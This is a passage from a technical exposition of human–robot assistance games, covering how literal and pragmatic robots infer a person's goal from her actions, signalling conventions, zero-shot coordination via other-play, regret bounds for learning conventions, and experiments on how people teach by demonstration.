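At a belief of 0.4, placing the last block on the side is worth 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the robot, and placing it on top is worth 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, so it chooses the top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her own block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and completes it with a block on the side. It therefore builds the wrong shape whatever she does. The same happens for any prior below 1/3, the value at which the ceiling reaches 0.5. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot incorrigible in this situation because none of her actions would correct it. Lazarski had already proved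 such a bound in a Princeton thesis, *One Step to Alignment* (2026).

This kind of ceiling appears whenever all the best actions for the true goal are also best for some other goal. With many goals, the robot drops those for which the observed action isn't best, divides each remaining goal's prior probability by the number of best actions for that goal, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

The ceiling also depends on what counts as a separate action. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac treat the four sides of the tower as one action because the finished shapes differ only by a rotation. If the robot counted each side separately, k would be 4 and m would be 5, and the ceiling would drop from 0.40 to 0.29. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem in predictions of human behaviour. When people could pass an obstacle by one path on the left or one on the right,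 47.5% went left. A second group had two more paths on the right, both similar to the original right-hand path. A Boltzmann model predicted that only 23% of this group would go left, but 41% did, so people seem to treat near-duplicates more like a single option.

### One round of mutual reasoning

Now suppose the person anticipates the literal robot, and imagines it with βᴿ = 1, so that it sometimes picks the worse reply. The reward table and the formulas for the four levels give the following values for a prior of 0.25.

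| Her block | Literal robot's belief in the wide shape | Chance that it replies with the side | Value if she wants the wide shape | Value if she wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.40 | 40% | 0.80 | 1.20 |
| Top | 0.00 | 88% | −0.24 | 1.76 |

Her only best action is now to place her block on the side if she wants the wide shape and on top if she wants the tall one. A person working alone who wanted the tall shape would have found both actions equally good. But placing the block on top makes the literal robot certain of her goal, so the robot makes fewer mistakes.

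Each goal now has its own action, so the pragmatic robot can infer the goal from the action. A perfectly rational person places her block on the side only if she wants the wide shape, so when she does, the robot's belief in the wide shape rises from 0.25 to 1. It adds a second block on the side, and the pair earns 2. If she places her block on top, the robot places its own on the side, and the pair earns 2 for the tall shape. The earlier ceiling no longer applies, and the same is true for every prior strictly between 0 and 1.

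### When one round is enough

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this solution is optimal for the whole remaining game under two conditions. First, the teaching person's best actions for one goal must never be among her best actions for another, so that each one signals a single goal. Second, after any of these actions, the pair must still be able to earn as much reward as if the robot had known the goal from the start.

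The person's first action reveals the goal to the robot, and she loses no reward by choosing it. The pair therefore earns as much as a fully informed pair would, which is the most any policies can earn. Because their policies are jointly optimal, they are also an equilibrium. The QMDP assumption that all doubt vanishes after one step can make an assistant wait forever, but it is correct here because her action removes the doubt.

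Both conditions fail in the simplified kitchen. Setting out the tomato takes effort, and the reasoning never makes it a signal, because greedy play with a literal robot is an equilibrium. In the block game, greedy play differs slightly between the goals, and the next two levels of reasoning turn that difference into a clear signal.

The office-supply game also violates both conditions, but it needs only one round of best responses. The theorem doesn't cover such games, so each one needs a separate check.

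For games that the theorem does cover, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an algorithm, Pragmatic–Pedagogic Best Response:

1. Find the greedy person's best actions for each goal.
2. For each action she might take, compute the literal robot's belief and its noisy reply.
3. For each goal, compute the value of her actions against these replies and keep the best ones as signals.
4. Report failure if two goals share a signal, or if a signal reduces the reward that an informed pair could earn.
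5. Otherwise, return the list of goals and their signals.

When the person acts, the robot looks up her action in the list and does what is best for the matching goal. The running time is proportional to |Θ| × |Aᴴ| × |Aᴿ|. With six goals and four actions for each player, that is 96 combinations, whereas the coordinator has 16,384 actions to choose from at a single step. The algorithm still needs a separate calculation for every goal, so it suits only short lists of goals.

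### Why the imagined robot must make mistakes

The result depends on noise in the choices of the literal robot, which is the robot the person imagines. If that robot always chose its best reply, then with a prior of 0.25 it would choose the top after the person chose the side, and the side after she chose the top. A person who wanted the wide shape would earn 0 from either action, and a person who wanted the tall shape would earn 2 from either. Neither would prefer one action to the other, so the pragmatic robot could not infer from the person's action which shape she wanted.

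With some noise, a robot that has seen her use the side may follow with the side by mistake, which is what she needs for the wide shape. As βᴿ grows, this mistake becomes rarer, and the advantage of the right signal shrinks roughly as 2·exp(−κβᴿ), with

κ = 2(1 − 3b) / (1 + b)

Here κ is how much more the literal robot values its preferred reply after seeing the side. For a prior of 0.25, κ is 0.4, and the advantage of signalling falls to about 0.04 by βᴿ = 10. Too much noise is also a problem, because a person who wanted the tall shape would gain almost nothing from using the top if the imagined robot replied almost at random. The designer therefore has to choose an intermediate βᴿ, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use βᴿ = 1 for most of their calculations. For priors above 1/3, an imagined robot without noise also works. The real robot always takes its best action.

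The theorem also assumes a perfectly rational person, who acts on any advantage, however small. The next table is calculated from the same formulas with βᴿ = 1. It shows how rational the pragmatic robot must assume the person is before a block on the side can raise its belief in the wide shape to 50%.

| Prior for the wide shape | Literal robot's ceiling | βᴴ needed by the pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
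| 0.25 | 0.40 | About 1.7 |
| 0.10 | 0.18 | About 10 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 | About 270 |

A βᴴ of 1.7 is modest, but 270 is extreme. With a prior of 0.01, a person who wants the tall shape gains only about 0.017 by choosing the top over the side, less than 1% of the reward for a finished shape. The robot has to assume that she almost never overlooks this difference. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac conclude that she can correct the pragmatic robot whatever it believes at first, but when the robot is almost certain of the wrong goal, this holds only if her judgement is nearly perfect.

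A person who wants the tall shape but isn't thinking about signalling may well place her block on the side. A pragmatic robot that treats this as proof that she wants the wide shape will complete it. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* argues for literal robots because of such errors, while Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that pragmatic robots give the person more control.

### When one action must stand for two goals

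Each goal needs its own signal, so a person with two actions can't signal three goals. For example, the block game could have a third shape, a pole with both remaining blocks on top. To complete the wide shape, the robot must place its block on the side after the person places one there. To complete the pole, it must place its block on top after the person does. The tall shape requires the opposite reply in both cases, so no pair of policies can complete all three shapes.

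The algorithm reports failure here, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave such games to future work. In a longer game, the first action could narrow down the possible goals and later actions could resolve the remaining uncertainty, but the robot would again have to plan over several steps.

A proof by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues shows why the problem is much harder when several wishes must share a signal. They consider a game in which the person's action is only a signal and doesn't affect the reward. Each robot action satisfies only some of her possible wishes. If she has k signals, the robot can attach one action to each, so the pair must find the k robot actions that together satisfy the most wishes. This is the maximum coverage problem, and its difficulty leads to the 63% limit on efficient algorithms. If there are enough signals for every wish to have its own, the pair can match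 each wish with an action that satisfies it.

### Do people reason in this way?

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac validate their method by computing both robots' beliefs in the block game for a range of priors and rationality parameters. The curves confirm the formulas, but the validation did not involve anyone building with the robot.

*Pragmatic Reasoning in Design* (Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues, 2026) tested similar levels of reasoning with people. In its game, a designer knows which key opens which door in a small maze and places the keys on trays. The keys look alike, so a user must infer from their placement which door each one opens. The roles are partly reversed, because the designer, who is the helper, has the private information and both players know the user's goal. A literal designer chooses a tray that makes the user's route short, and a literal user assumes that a key opens a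 nearby door. A pragmatic designer also considers what the literal user will infer, and a pragmatic user assumes that the designer has done so.

Sixty people played as designers and another 50 as users. The pragmatic model's predictions of where designers would put the keys correlated at 0.95 with their actual choices, compared with 0.32 for the literal model. For users, the correlations were much closer, at 0.95 for the pragmatic model and 0.91 for the literal model, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Ying and colleagues chose the models' parameters to fit the same data, which inflates the correlations for both models.

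The users' answers are most revealing where the literal model gives both doors a probability of one half, as in one maze where a key lay on a tray equally far from each. People favoured door 2, as the pragmatic model predicted, because a helpful designer would have put the key to door 1 on a tray further to the left. The pragmatic robot in the block game reasons the same way when it concludes that a person who wanted the tall shape would have used the top. But the users in this study knew that another person had arranged the room to help them, and in at least one maze some designers simply chose the most efficient tray.

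## Several equilibria, and how partners settle on one

Teaching through actions works only if the person and the robot attach the same meaning to an action. The levels of reasoning in the previous section lead both players to the same meaning because they start from the same model of a greedy person. Players who start from a different model may settle on another meaning, and both can then do worse than under greedy play.

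### Best for each player, best for the pair

A joint optimum is always an equilibrium, because no other pair of policies earns more. But an equilibrium may not be a joint optimum, because it only has to earn at least as much as the pairs that change one player's policy. In the simplified kitchen, where each player has four deterministic policies, only 6 of the 15 other pairs do this. For a smaller example, suppose a person and a robot tidy a shelf together, and each can sort by colour or by size.

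| | Robot sorts by colour | Robot sorts by size |
|---|---|---|
| Person sorts by colour | 10 | 0 |
| Person sorts by size | 0 | 6 |

If both players sort by size, they earn 6. If only one of them switched to colour, they would earn 0, so sorting by size is an equilibrium even though they would earn 10 if both sorted by colour. The person should try colour only if she thinks the robot is more than 37.5% likely to do the same.

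In team theory, a set of policies is person-by-person optimal if no member can improve it by changing only their own policy, and team-optimal if no other set earns more. The two standards coincide in Radner's theorem because, with smooth, strictly convex cost functions, members can reach the best policies through small changes made one member at a time. In the shelf example, small changes aren't possible, and both players have to switch at once to do better.

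### A reversed convention

In the best equilibrium of the office-supply game, the person makes two staples to ask for staples and two paperclips to ask for paperclips. Suppose the players swap these signals, so that the robot answers two paperclips with 90 staples and two staples with 90 paperclips.

| Her action | Robot's reply | Combined output | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 90) | (2, 90) | 90 − 88θ |
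| (1, 1) | (50, 50) | (51, 51) | 51 |
| (0, 2) | (90, 0) | (90, 2) | 2 + 88θ |

She picks the row with the highest reward, so she makes two paperclips if θ is below 39/88 (about 0.443), one of each if it is between 39/88 and 49/88 (about 0.557), and two staples if it is higher. When the robot sees two paperclips, it infers that θ is between 0 and 39/88, with a mean of about 0.22, so its best reply is to make 90 staples. The other two replies are best for similar reasons, so the reversed convention is an equilibrium. A person who cares only about staples would do worse by abandoning it alone. If she made two staples, the robot would make 90 paperclips, and she would earn 2 instead of 90.

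Averaged over θ, the pair earns

2 ∫ (90 − 88θ) dθ + 51 × 10/88 ≈ 68.28

where the integral runs from 0 to 39/88. Greedy play with a robot that interprets it correctly earns 69. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not discuss this equilibrium, and the figures here and in the next table are arithmetic from their payoffs.

| Person's policy | Robot answers two staples with staples | Robot answers two staples with paperclips |
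|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69.00 | 24.00 |
| Best equilibrium | 69.27 | 24.80 |
| Reversed equilibrium | 23.87 | 68.28 |

The reversed convention earns only about 1% less than greedy play. But if the person follows one convention and the robot the other, they earn about 24, less than half of the 51.5 they would earn if the robot made 50 of each without watching her. Equilibrium play therefore beats greedy play only if both partners reach the same good equilibrium, and here the most they can gain is 0.27.

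If a robot considers only these two equilibria and isn't sure which one she uses, it should answer two staples with 90 staples only when it is more than about 60% sure that she uses the natural one. If it is between about 40% and 60% sure, it does better to make 50 of each.

### Choosing without talking

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise that computing the best pair of policies doesn't solve the game for two independent players. They call the remaining difficulty a coordination problem and leave it to future work. It can arise even among equally good equilibria. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, illustrate it with two strangers who must each choose one of ten levers. Each earns 1 if they choose the same lever and nothing otherwise. The game has ten optimal pairs of choices, but the strangers can't tell the levers apart, so they match only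 one time in ten.

Now suppose that one of the levers gives a reward of 0.9 instead of 1. It is the only lever that differs from the rest, so two careful strangers can both choose it and earn 0.9. If each chose one of the better levers at random, they would earn 1/9 on average.

If the same two players meet repeatedly, they may do better by looking for a common lever that pays 1. They could choose among the nine at random until they match, then keep that lever. This beats the safe lever only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.986. If both know that the person will keep her first lever and the robot will copy it, a γ above about 0.89 is enough. *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999) proposes a planning method for such decisions. It adds the state of the coordination mechanism, such as whether the players have already matched, to the state of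 the world. The players can then compare the long-term value of trying to coordinate with that of avoiding the coordination problem.

But the rule that the robot copies the person is itself a convention, which the players also need a way to settle on. They could agree on it before play. *Planning, Learning and Coordination in Multiagent Decision Processes* (1996) discusses conventions that the players learn and conventions that somebody imposes, which it also calls social laws. The maker of an office robot could explain its signals in the manual, and the user could rely on them in every later task.

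People can also coordinate on what stands out. The economist Thomas Schelling asked where you would go to meet a friend in New York City if you had not agreed on a place. A place you would both be likely to think of is a focal point. Hu and colleagues observe that focal points usually depend on labels that mean something to both players because of their shared background. In the office-supply game, making staples is a natural way to ask for staples, and a reversed convention would probably surprise most users.

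Greedy play gives the partners another shared starting point. Suppose the robot begins with its best response to a greedy person, and the two then take turns choosing best responses to each other. Both maximise the same expected reward J, so no step can lower it. This rules out the reversed convention in the office-supply game, which has a lower J than the starting pair. The partners may still miss the joint optimum, as they do in the simplified kitchen.

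### Training without arbitrary conventions

Programs that learn a cooperative game through self-play, which means playing with copies of themselves, tend to develop conventions that other partners don't share. Self-play works well as long as each program keeps the partner it trained with. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of playing well with a new partner from the first game.

The method of Hu and colleagues, other-play, uses the symmetries of the game. A symmetry is a relabelling of states, observations and actions that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, like swapping two levers that both pay 1. Other-play chooses the policy pair π that maximises

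E[ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where π¹ and π² are the two players' policies, and φ is a symmetry drawn at random and applied to the partner's policy. A pair that relies on one of nine identical levers does badly, because the relabelling usually moves the partner to another lever. Other-play therefore picks the 0.9 lever, which self-play would never choose. Hu and colleagues prove that if two designers who can't communicate both use other-play, neither can gain by using a different learning rule.

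Swapping paperclips with staples, and θ with 1 − θ, is a symmetry of the office-supply game that leaves both conventions unchanged. For example, the natural convention's rule that two staples are a request for staples becomes its rule that two paperclips are a request for paperclips. Other-play still selects the natural convention, because that convention earns 69.27 and the other earns 68.28. The person's own two items, worth at most 2 out of about 69, determine which convention it selects.

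If her items were worth nothing, her three actions would be interchangeable, and other-play could not give any of them a meaning. The robot would make 50 of each and earn 50, compared with about 67.8 if they had agreed on a code. A person would probably still use staples to ask for staples, because the names match, but other-play ignores names. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) addresses this weakness by having agents use shared attention to decide which object to coordinate on when several remain interchangeable.

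Hu and colleagues tested other-play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own, and give each other hints about colours and numbers. The maximum score is 25 points. The game's symmetries are the permutations of its five colours. For each training method, the researchers trained 12 programs and paired them with one another.

| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score with separately trained partners |
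|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with a card-prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Both additions | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Self-play programs played very well with the partners they had trained with and were almost useless with others. One used a colour hint to mean "discard the first card", and another took the same hint to mean "play the second card". The card-prediction task, in which a program predicts whether its own cards are playable, helped more than other-play alone, perhaps because it encourages programs to rely on what hints reveal about the cards. One program trained with other-play still used a hint of any colour to mean "play the fifth card". Like the reversed convention, this rule stays the same under every relabelling.

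Twenty members of a board game club also played one game with an other-play program and one with a self-play program. They scored an average of 15.75 with the other-play program and 9.15 with the self-play program. This is encouraging, but the programs came from different training runs and setups, so other-play may not account for the whole difference. The theory also covers only partners who have prepared for strangers in the same way, which the club members had not.

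Levels of reasoning did not solve the problem in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues tried a version with up to five levels, and separately trained programs never averaged more than 2.5 points together. A later method, off-belief learning, is closer to the reasoning that starts from greedy play. According to *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026), programs at its first level interpret past actions only by their literal content, and those at later levels can read more into them. This avoids accidental codes but can exclude useful ones. In the simplified kitchen, a tomato carries no literal information about soup, so a robot at the first level would keep making sandwiches.

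Other recent work prepares programs for a wider range of partners. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026) block some states during training to expose a program to many kinds of suboptimal partners, and also report good results with people. The agent in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) estimates its partner's type of strategy and adapts while they play. Adapting during play seems better suited to an assistant, which often has time to learn its user's habits.

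### Learning a convention over many rounds

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove how well a person and a robot can do if they learn together over T rounds. The person's wish θₜ may change from round to round, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. Because the robot sees the rewards in this version of the game, it can learn a convention by trial and error.

Their measure of success is assistance regret:

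Regret = α · max Σ r(πᴴ, πᴿ; θₜ) − Σ r(πᴴₜ, πᴿₜ; θₜ)

Both sums run over all the rounds. The maximum is what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen with knowledge of every wish, would have earned. The last sum is what the players actually earned. They aim for a share α of the maximum. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero.

The person does most of the planning. After each round she knows her wish in that round and what every pair of actions would have earned, so she can run an algorithm that chooses policies for both players. She follows her own policy but can't tell the robot which policy the algorithm chose for it.

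The robot has to discover it from the rewards. It runs a separate learning algorithm for each action the person might take, and each algorithm learns which reply has recently earned the most. In a repeated version of the simplified kitchen, the person might start setting out tomatoes for soup before the robot has learned to respond to the signal. Each time, she loses 0.3 and gets a sandwich. Once the robot tries soup after a tomato, the pair earns 0.7, and the robot has a reason to try soup again.

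This works only if she is patient. If she keeps changing what her actions mean, the robot's experience becomes outdated before it can use it. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that the total regret is at most the regret of her planning algorithm plus the cost of the robot's learning, apart from a small allowance for unusually many changes. With p changes of policy, the robot's part grows roughly as √(Tp). They therefore design the person's algorithm to change policy rarely, about √T times, and the robot's to adapt quickly. The combined rate is

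√(T × √T) = T^(3/4)

apart from logarithms and factors that depend on the number of actions. If T is 10,000, T^(3/4) is 1,000, or 0.1 per round. But the other factors are large. With ten actions for each player, they multiply the bound by about 100, so even without the logarithms it promises nothing until the players have completed 100 million rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that the dependence on the number of actions may be looser than necessary.

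If the players agree on a code before the game, the rate improves to √T, which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. They share a random string of actions and a list that assigns a sequence of actions to each robot policy. When the person changes policy, she plays the string as an alarm, then the sequence for the policy she wants the robot to use. The string is long enough that it will probably never occur by accident. With ten actions each and 10,000 rounds, the alarm takes 8 rounds and the message 10, and she ignores her current wishes during those 18 rounds. It is not known whether players can reach the same rate without agreeing on a code.

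### Why the guarantee stops at 63%

Both rates apply to α = 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. Part of the reason lies in how the planning algorithm avoids an enormous search. Instead of trying every robot policy, it assigns a weight to each possible reply to each of the person's actions, improves the weights gradually, and then uses them as probabilities to draw a definite policy. Suppose that k different signals could each lead to a reply that satisfies a particular wish, and that each of these replies has a weight of 1/k. Together the weights promise to satisfy the wish completely. But if the algorithm draws the replies independently, the chance that at least one of them is in the final policy is

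1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ

which is 75% for k = 2, about 70% for k = 3, and close to 63% for large k.

Unless RP = NP, which few computer scientists expect, no efficient algorithm can avoid the loss in every game. The proof uses the maximum coverage problem from the previous section. It is NP-hard to tell whether some k robot actions satisfy every wish or no k actions satisfy much more than 63% of them, even when we know that one of the two is true. Suppose that efficient learners could guarantee a larger share in the long run. We could let them play with randomly drawn wishes for a limited number of rounds and check every pair of policies they used. If all the wishes could be satisfied, some pair would probably exceed the 63% mark, and otherwise none could. This would be a fast randomised method for an NP-hard problem, so RP would equal NP.

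The limit applies to the worst cases among large games. The simplified kitchen has only four robot policies, so a planner can try them all. The guarantee is also too weak to be useful here. If we rescale the kitchen's rewards to lie between 0 and 1, 63% of the optimum is about 0.45 on the original scale, but greedy play already earns 0.60. The learners might do much better than their guarantee, but the theorem doesn't show that they will leave the poor equilibrium.

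### What the theorems ask of the person

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let the robot use many learning algorithms, and it needs to know only its own actions and the rewards it receives. They require much more of the person, who has to remember her past wishes, compute a plan for both players and keep to it while the robot learns. If she plays greedily in every round instead, the robot can still learn its best response to her, but the pair may stay in a poor equilibrium, as in the kitchen.

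The proofs also require her wishes to follow a sequence fixed before the game began. If an opponent could choose each wish after studying the players' past behaviour, the average loss might never disappear. With three wishes and only two signals, the opponent can force a loss of at least 1/6 per round. Real wishes are seldom chosen to cause losses, but they do depend on what has happened. Somebody who has just received a cup of tea is less likely to want another, and the proofs don't cover even this harmless dependence.

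An earlier convergence argument applies to far more general environments, in which neither player needs to observe the other directly. It assumes that the person eventually acts almost optimally and that she can teach the robot, meaning that whenever the robot keeps misjudging the reward by more than some amount, she loses more than that amount by not correcting it. Under these assumptions, if the robot repeatedly draws a hypothesis from its belief and acts on it for a while, the probability that the players' policies are approximate best responses to each other approaches 1. The teaching assumption takes much of the difficulty for granted, since it requires that correcting the robot is possible and worth the effort. The argument also guarantees only an approximate equilibrium, which may be a poor one.

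## What people do, and what a wrong model of them costs

Every method so far assumes something about the person, for example that she plays greedily or that she teaches. Experiments show that many people do teach when they know somebody will learn from them, but not quite as the models predict. A designer therefore has to ask which assumption does less harm when it is wrong.

### Showing a task and doing it

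*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compared people who did a task with people who showed it to somebody else. In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved across a grid with three possible goals. All of them knew which goal held the reward. One group earned a bonus for reaching it. The other group's bonus depended on a partner who would watch their moves without knowing where the reward was.

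One of the goals lay up and to the right of the start, and people could reach it by going up first or right first. But another goal lay at the lower right, so anyone who went right first would seem to be heading there. Each goal came up three times, and for two of the goals Ho and colleagues counted how often people took the clearer route. Although the end of any path would have revealed the goal, the showing group took the clearer route an average of 1.82 times out of three, compared with 1.05 for the doing group.

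For the third goal, the model of teaching predicted no difference between the groups, but people in the showing group more often took paths that changed direction more than once. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people were trying to look as if they were heading straight for the goal. The researchers noticed the pattern only after looking at the paths, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but it was an early sign that people teach in ways the model leaves out.

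The second experiment is close to an apprenticeship game. Another 60 people crossed a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. White tiles were always safe, while orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a penalty of 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. Everyone knew which colours were safe. People in the showing group also knew that somebody would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that this person's points would be added to their bonus.

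The doing group took efficient routes. The showing group behaved differently in three ways that the model had predicted.

| Average behaviour | Doing | Showing |
|---|---|---|
| Variety of coloured tiles visited (entropy) | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Share of visits to coloured tiles, after the first one | 82% | 87% |
| Returns to a position already visited | 0.10 | 1.38 |

These habits make sense for a teacher. The watcher learns nothing from a step onto a white tile, because white is always safe, but a step onto orange when white is available suggests that orange is safe too. Repeating the step strengthens the evidence for a watcher who counts each step separately. Suppose a step onto orange is twice as likely if orange is safe as if it isn't. One step then raises the odds that orange is safe from even to 2 to 1, and three steps raise them to 8 to 1.

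Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard IRL algorithm, which assumes that the demonstrator is only doing the task. The algorithm recovered the rewards more accurately from the showing group's paths. A literal robot can therefore benefit from teaching that its model doesn't account for.

People lost almost no reward by teaching in this game. Extra steps carried no penalty, and the two groups won about the same number of points. The experiment shows that people will take a detour to teach, but not whether they would give up reward to do so, as the person in the simplified kitchen must when she sets out a tomato.

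### What a watcher gains from knowing

Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018) studied the learner in a follow-up, *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*. They used all 464 paths from the coloured-tile experiment, eight from each of the 58 people with complete data. New participants each watched one path and judged which colours were safe, winning or losing 5 cents for each answer. Half were told that the person they were watching knew about them and was trying to show them which colours were safe, and the other half were not told this. Because the paths came from both groups in the earlier experiment, some watchers were told that an ordinary performance was a lesson, and others watched a lesson without knowing it was one.

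The demonstrator's behavior affected watchers' accuracy more than the watchers' interpretation of it did. Watching a path from the showing group multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.5, while being told that the path was a lesson multiplied them by about 1.14. If a watcher would otherwise be right 75% of the time, the first change would raise this to about 82% and the second to about 77%.

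Ho and colleagues found no significant interaction in which the instruction helped people who watched a real lesson and misled people who watched an ordinary performance. The watchers who were told they were seeing a lesson were also more confident, by about 3.6 points on a 100-point scale. Perhaps the instruction made people watch more closely, or perhaps they interpreted the paths as lessons only when the paths looked like lessons. A robot with a fixed model of a teacher would interpret every path as a lesson.

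The follow-up also introduced a new model of the teacher, which later tests used. At each step, she values

R + κ(b′ − b)

where R is the reward for the step, b and b′ are the probabilities that a literal watcher gives to the true reward function before and after it, and κ sets how much she cares about teaching. At κ = 0 she is greedy. The model also allows for noise in her choices. A statistical test favoured the teaching model over a simpler model without informative actions for seven of the eight reward functions in the showing group, and for only one of the eight in the doing group.

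### Which mistake is worse

A robot can interpret a person who is teaching it as if she were greedy, or a greedy person as if she were teaching. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan prove that, under certain conditions, the second mistake never yields more reward than the first.

Let U(person, robot) be the expected payoff of a pair. The proof has three steps:

1. U(teaching, pragmatic) ≥ U(teaching, literal), because the pragmatic robot is the best response to a teaching person.
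2. U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(greedy, literal), because the teaching person does at least as well with a literal robot as the greedy person does.
3. U(greedy, literal) ≥ U(greedy, pragmatic), because the literal robot is the best response to a greedy person.

The last two steps together give U(teaching, literal) ≥ U(greedy, pragmatic). The payoff can be the reward the pair earns or the accuracy of the robot's guess about θ. The same argument applies at higher levels of reasoning if each player's policy is built from the level below in the same way.

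The block game from the section on teaching gives a numerical example of the ranking. The person places a block on the side or on top, and the robot then places the last block. Suppose both players are perfectly rational, the prior probability of the wide shape is 0.25, and a finished shape earns a reward of 2. The averages below follow from the game's payoffs.

| Pair | She wants the wide shape | She wants the tall shape | Average |
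|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching person, pragmatic robot | 2 | 2 | 2.00 |
| Teaching person, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Greedy person, literal robot | 0 | 2 | 1.50 |
| Greedy person, pragmatic robot | 2 | 1 | 1.25 |

The literal robot always builds the tall shape. The pragmatic robot interprets a block on the side as a request for the wide shape. But a greedy person who wants the tall shape also starts with a block on the side half the time, and the robot then builds the wrong shape.

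The premises are fairly mild. The players must share a payoff, and each robot must play an exact best response to the person it expects. The person's teaching must do at least as well as greedy play when the robot is literal, but she need not be rational. Milli and Dragan call such teaching an improving response. This condition holds if she chooses how to teach by reasoning about a literal robot, but it can fail if she follows a convention that only a pragmatic robot understands.

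The simplified kitchen is such a case. The literal robot ignores a tomato, so a person who teaches earns only 0.48 with it, while a greedy person earns 0.60. A greedy person also earns 0.60 with the pragmatic robot, so the pragmatic robot is the safer choice in this game. The theorem still holds because the kitchen doesn't meet the second step's premise, but the example shows that the outcome depends heavily on where the person's teaching comes from.

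The theorem compares two robot-person pairs that differ in both the robot and the person, but a designer chooses only the robot. By definition, the literal robot does at least as well as the pragmatic one if the person is greedy, and no better if she teaches. The designer therefore needs to know which robot loses more when its assumption about the person is wrong. In the block game, the pragmatic robot loses 0.25 with a greedy person, while the literal robot loses 0.50 with a teaching one. If a share t of users teach, the pragmatic robot averages 1.25 + 0.75t and the literal robot 1.50, so the pragmatic robot is better when more than a third of users teach.

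The premises do imply that the literal robot's worst case is at least as good as the other robot's, since both do worst with a greedy person and the literal robot earns at least as much with her. A cautious designer might choose it for that reason. A designer who knows how many users teach should compare average earnings instead. In some games the choice makes no difference, as in the office-supply game, where the robot's best replies are the same whether the person plays greedily or follows the natural convention.

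### The test on real demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on demonstrations from the coloured-tile experiment, which had recruited 60 people. A literal robot and a pragmatic robot each inferred from the paths which of the eight reward functions was most likely. The payoff was the share of correct guesses. Milli and Dragan modelled the pragmatic robot's teacher using the formula with κ and the parameter values that had best matched human paths in the 2018 study.

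As the theorem predicts, the literal robot did significantly better with people who were trying to teach than the pragmatic robot did with people who were just doing the task. But the four pairs did not rank in the order the theorem gives. The best pair was the literal robot with people who were trying to teach, and the pragmatic robot did slightly, though not significantly, worse with the same people. On these data, a designer would have had no reason to choose the pragmatic robot for either group.

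When Milli and Dragan replaced the people with simulated teachers who followed the model exactly, the pragmatic robot did better than the literal one. So the problem must have come from some difference between the model and the people.

One possible explanation was that some people in the showing group weren't teaching. Milli and Dragan checked which model fit each person better. The greedy model fit better for 89.7% of the doing group, but the teaching model fit better for only 70.0% of the showing group. They then simulated a population in which 70% of people taught and the rest played greedily. The pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

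They also tried a model in which each person, at each step, chooses a teaching action with probability α and a greedy one otherwise. The best fit for the whole group was α = 0.5. Even a mixture with 1% of one type and 99% of the other fitted far better than either pure model, probably because a pure model gives some human actions a probability close to zero and a small share of the other model prevents this. In simulations with α = 0.5 for everybody, the pragmatic robot was right 97% of the time. When each simulated person had the value of α that fitted one of the real people, this fell to 90%. The individual values tended to cluster at two levels, so the average does not describe individuals well.

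A fall to 90% is too small to explain what happened with real people. At 90%, the pragmatic robot would still have beaten the literal one, but in the experiment it did slightly worse. People must therefore depart from the model in other ways that harm the pragmatic robot more, which Milli and Dragan don't identify. The swerving paths in Ho and colleagues' first experiment show that such departures exist.

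A pragmatic robot should generally be more sensitive, because it draws conclusions from what the person didn't do. If purple is safe and she forgets to step on it, a pragmatic robot may conclude that purple is dangerous, because a careful teacher would have shown that it was safe. A literal robot expects her to step on purple only if it is on her way, so it infers less from the omission. The pragmatic robot in the example of the pavement and the grass drew a stronger conclusion for the same reason.

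These results come from one task, in which people showed their paths to another person. They might have taught a robot differently. The payoff counted only correct guesses, whereas in an assistance game a wrong guess matters only if it leads the robot to act badly. For example, a robot that is wrong about cyan tiles loses no reward on a grid without them.

### Better prediction, worse inference

Milli and Dragan found that a more accurate model of the person did not improve the pragmatic robot's guesses about the reward. They gave the robot the mixture model, which predicted the showing group's actions far better than the pure teaching model did.

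A small example shows how this can happen. It has two possible wishes, θ₁ and θ₂, and three possible actions, x₁, x₂ and x₃. The data contain nine observations of people whose wishes are known.

| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with θ₁ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| People with θ₂ | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Two models of behaviour make the same predictions for people with θ₁, who choose x₁ with probability 2/3 and x₂ with probability 1/3. For people with θ₂, Model A predicts x₂ with probability 1/3 and x₃ with probability 2/3, which matches the data exactly. Model B swaps these two probabilities.

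To measure prediction, we multiply the probabilities that a model gives to all nine actions. The result is four times as high for model A:

A: (2/3)⁶ × (1/3)³

B: (2/3)⁴ × (1/3)⁵

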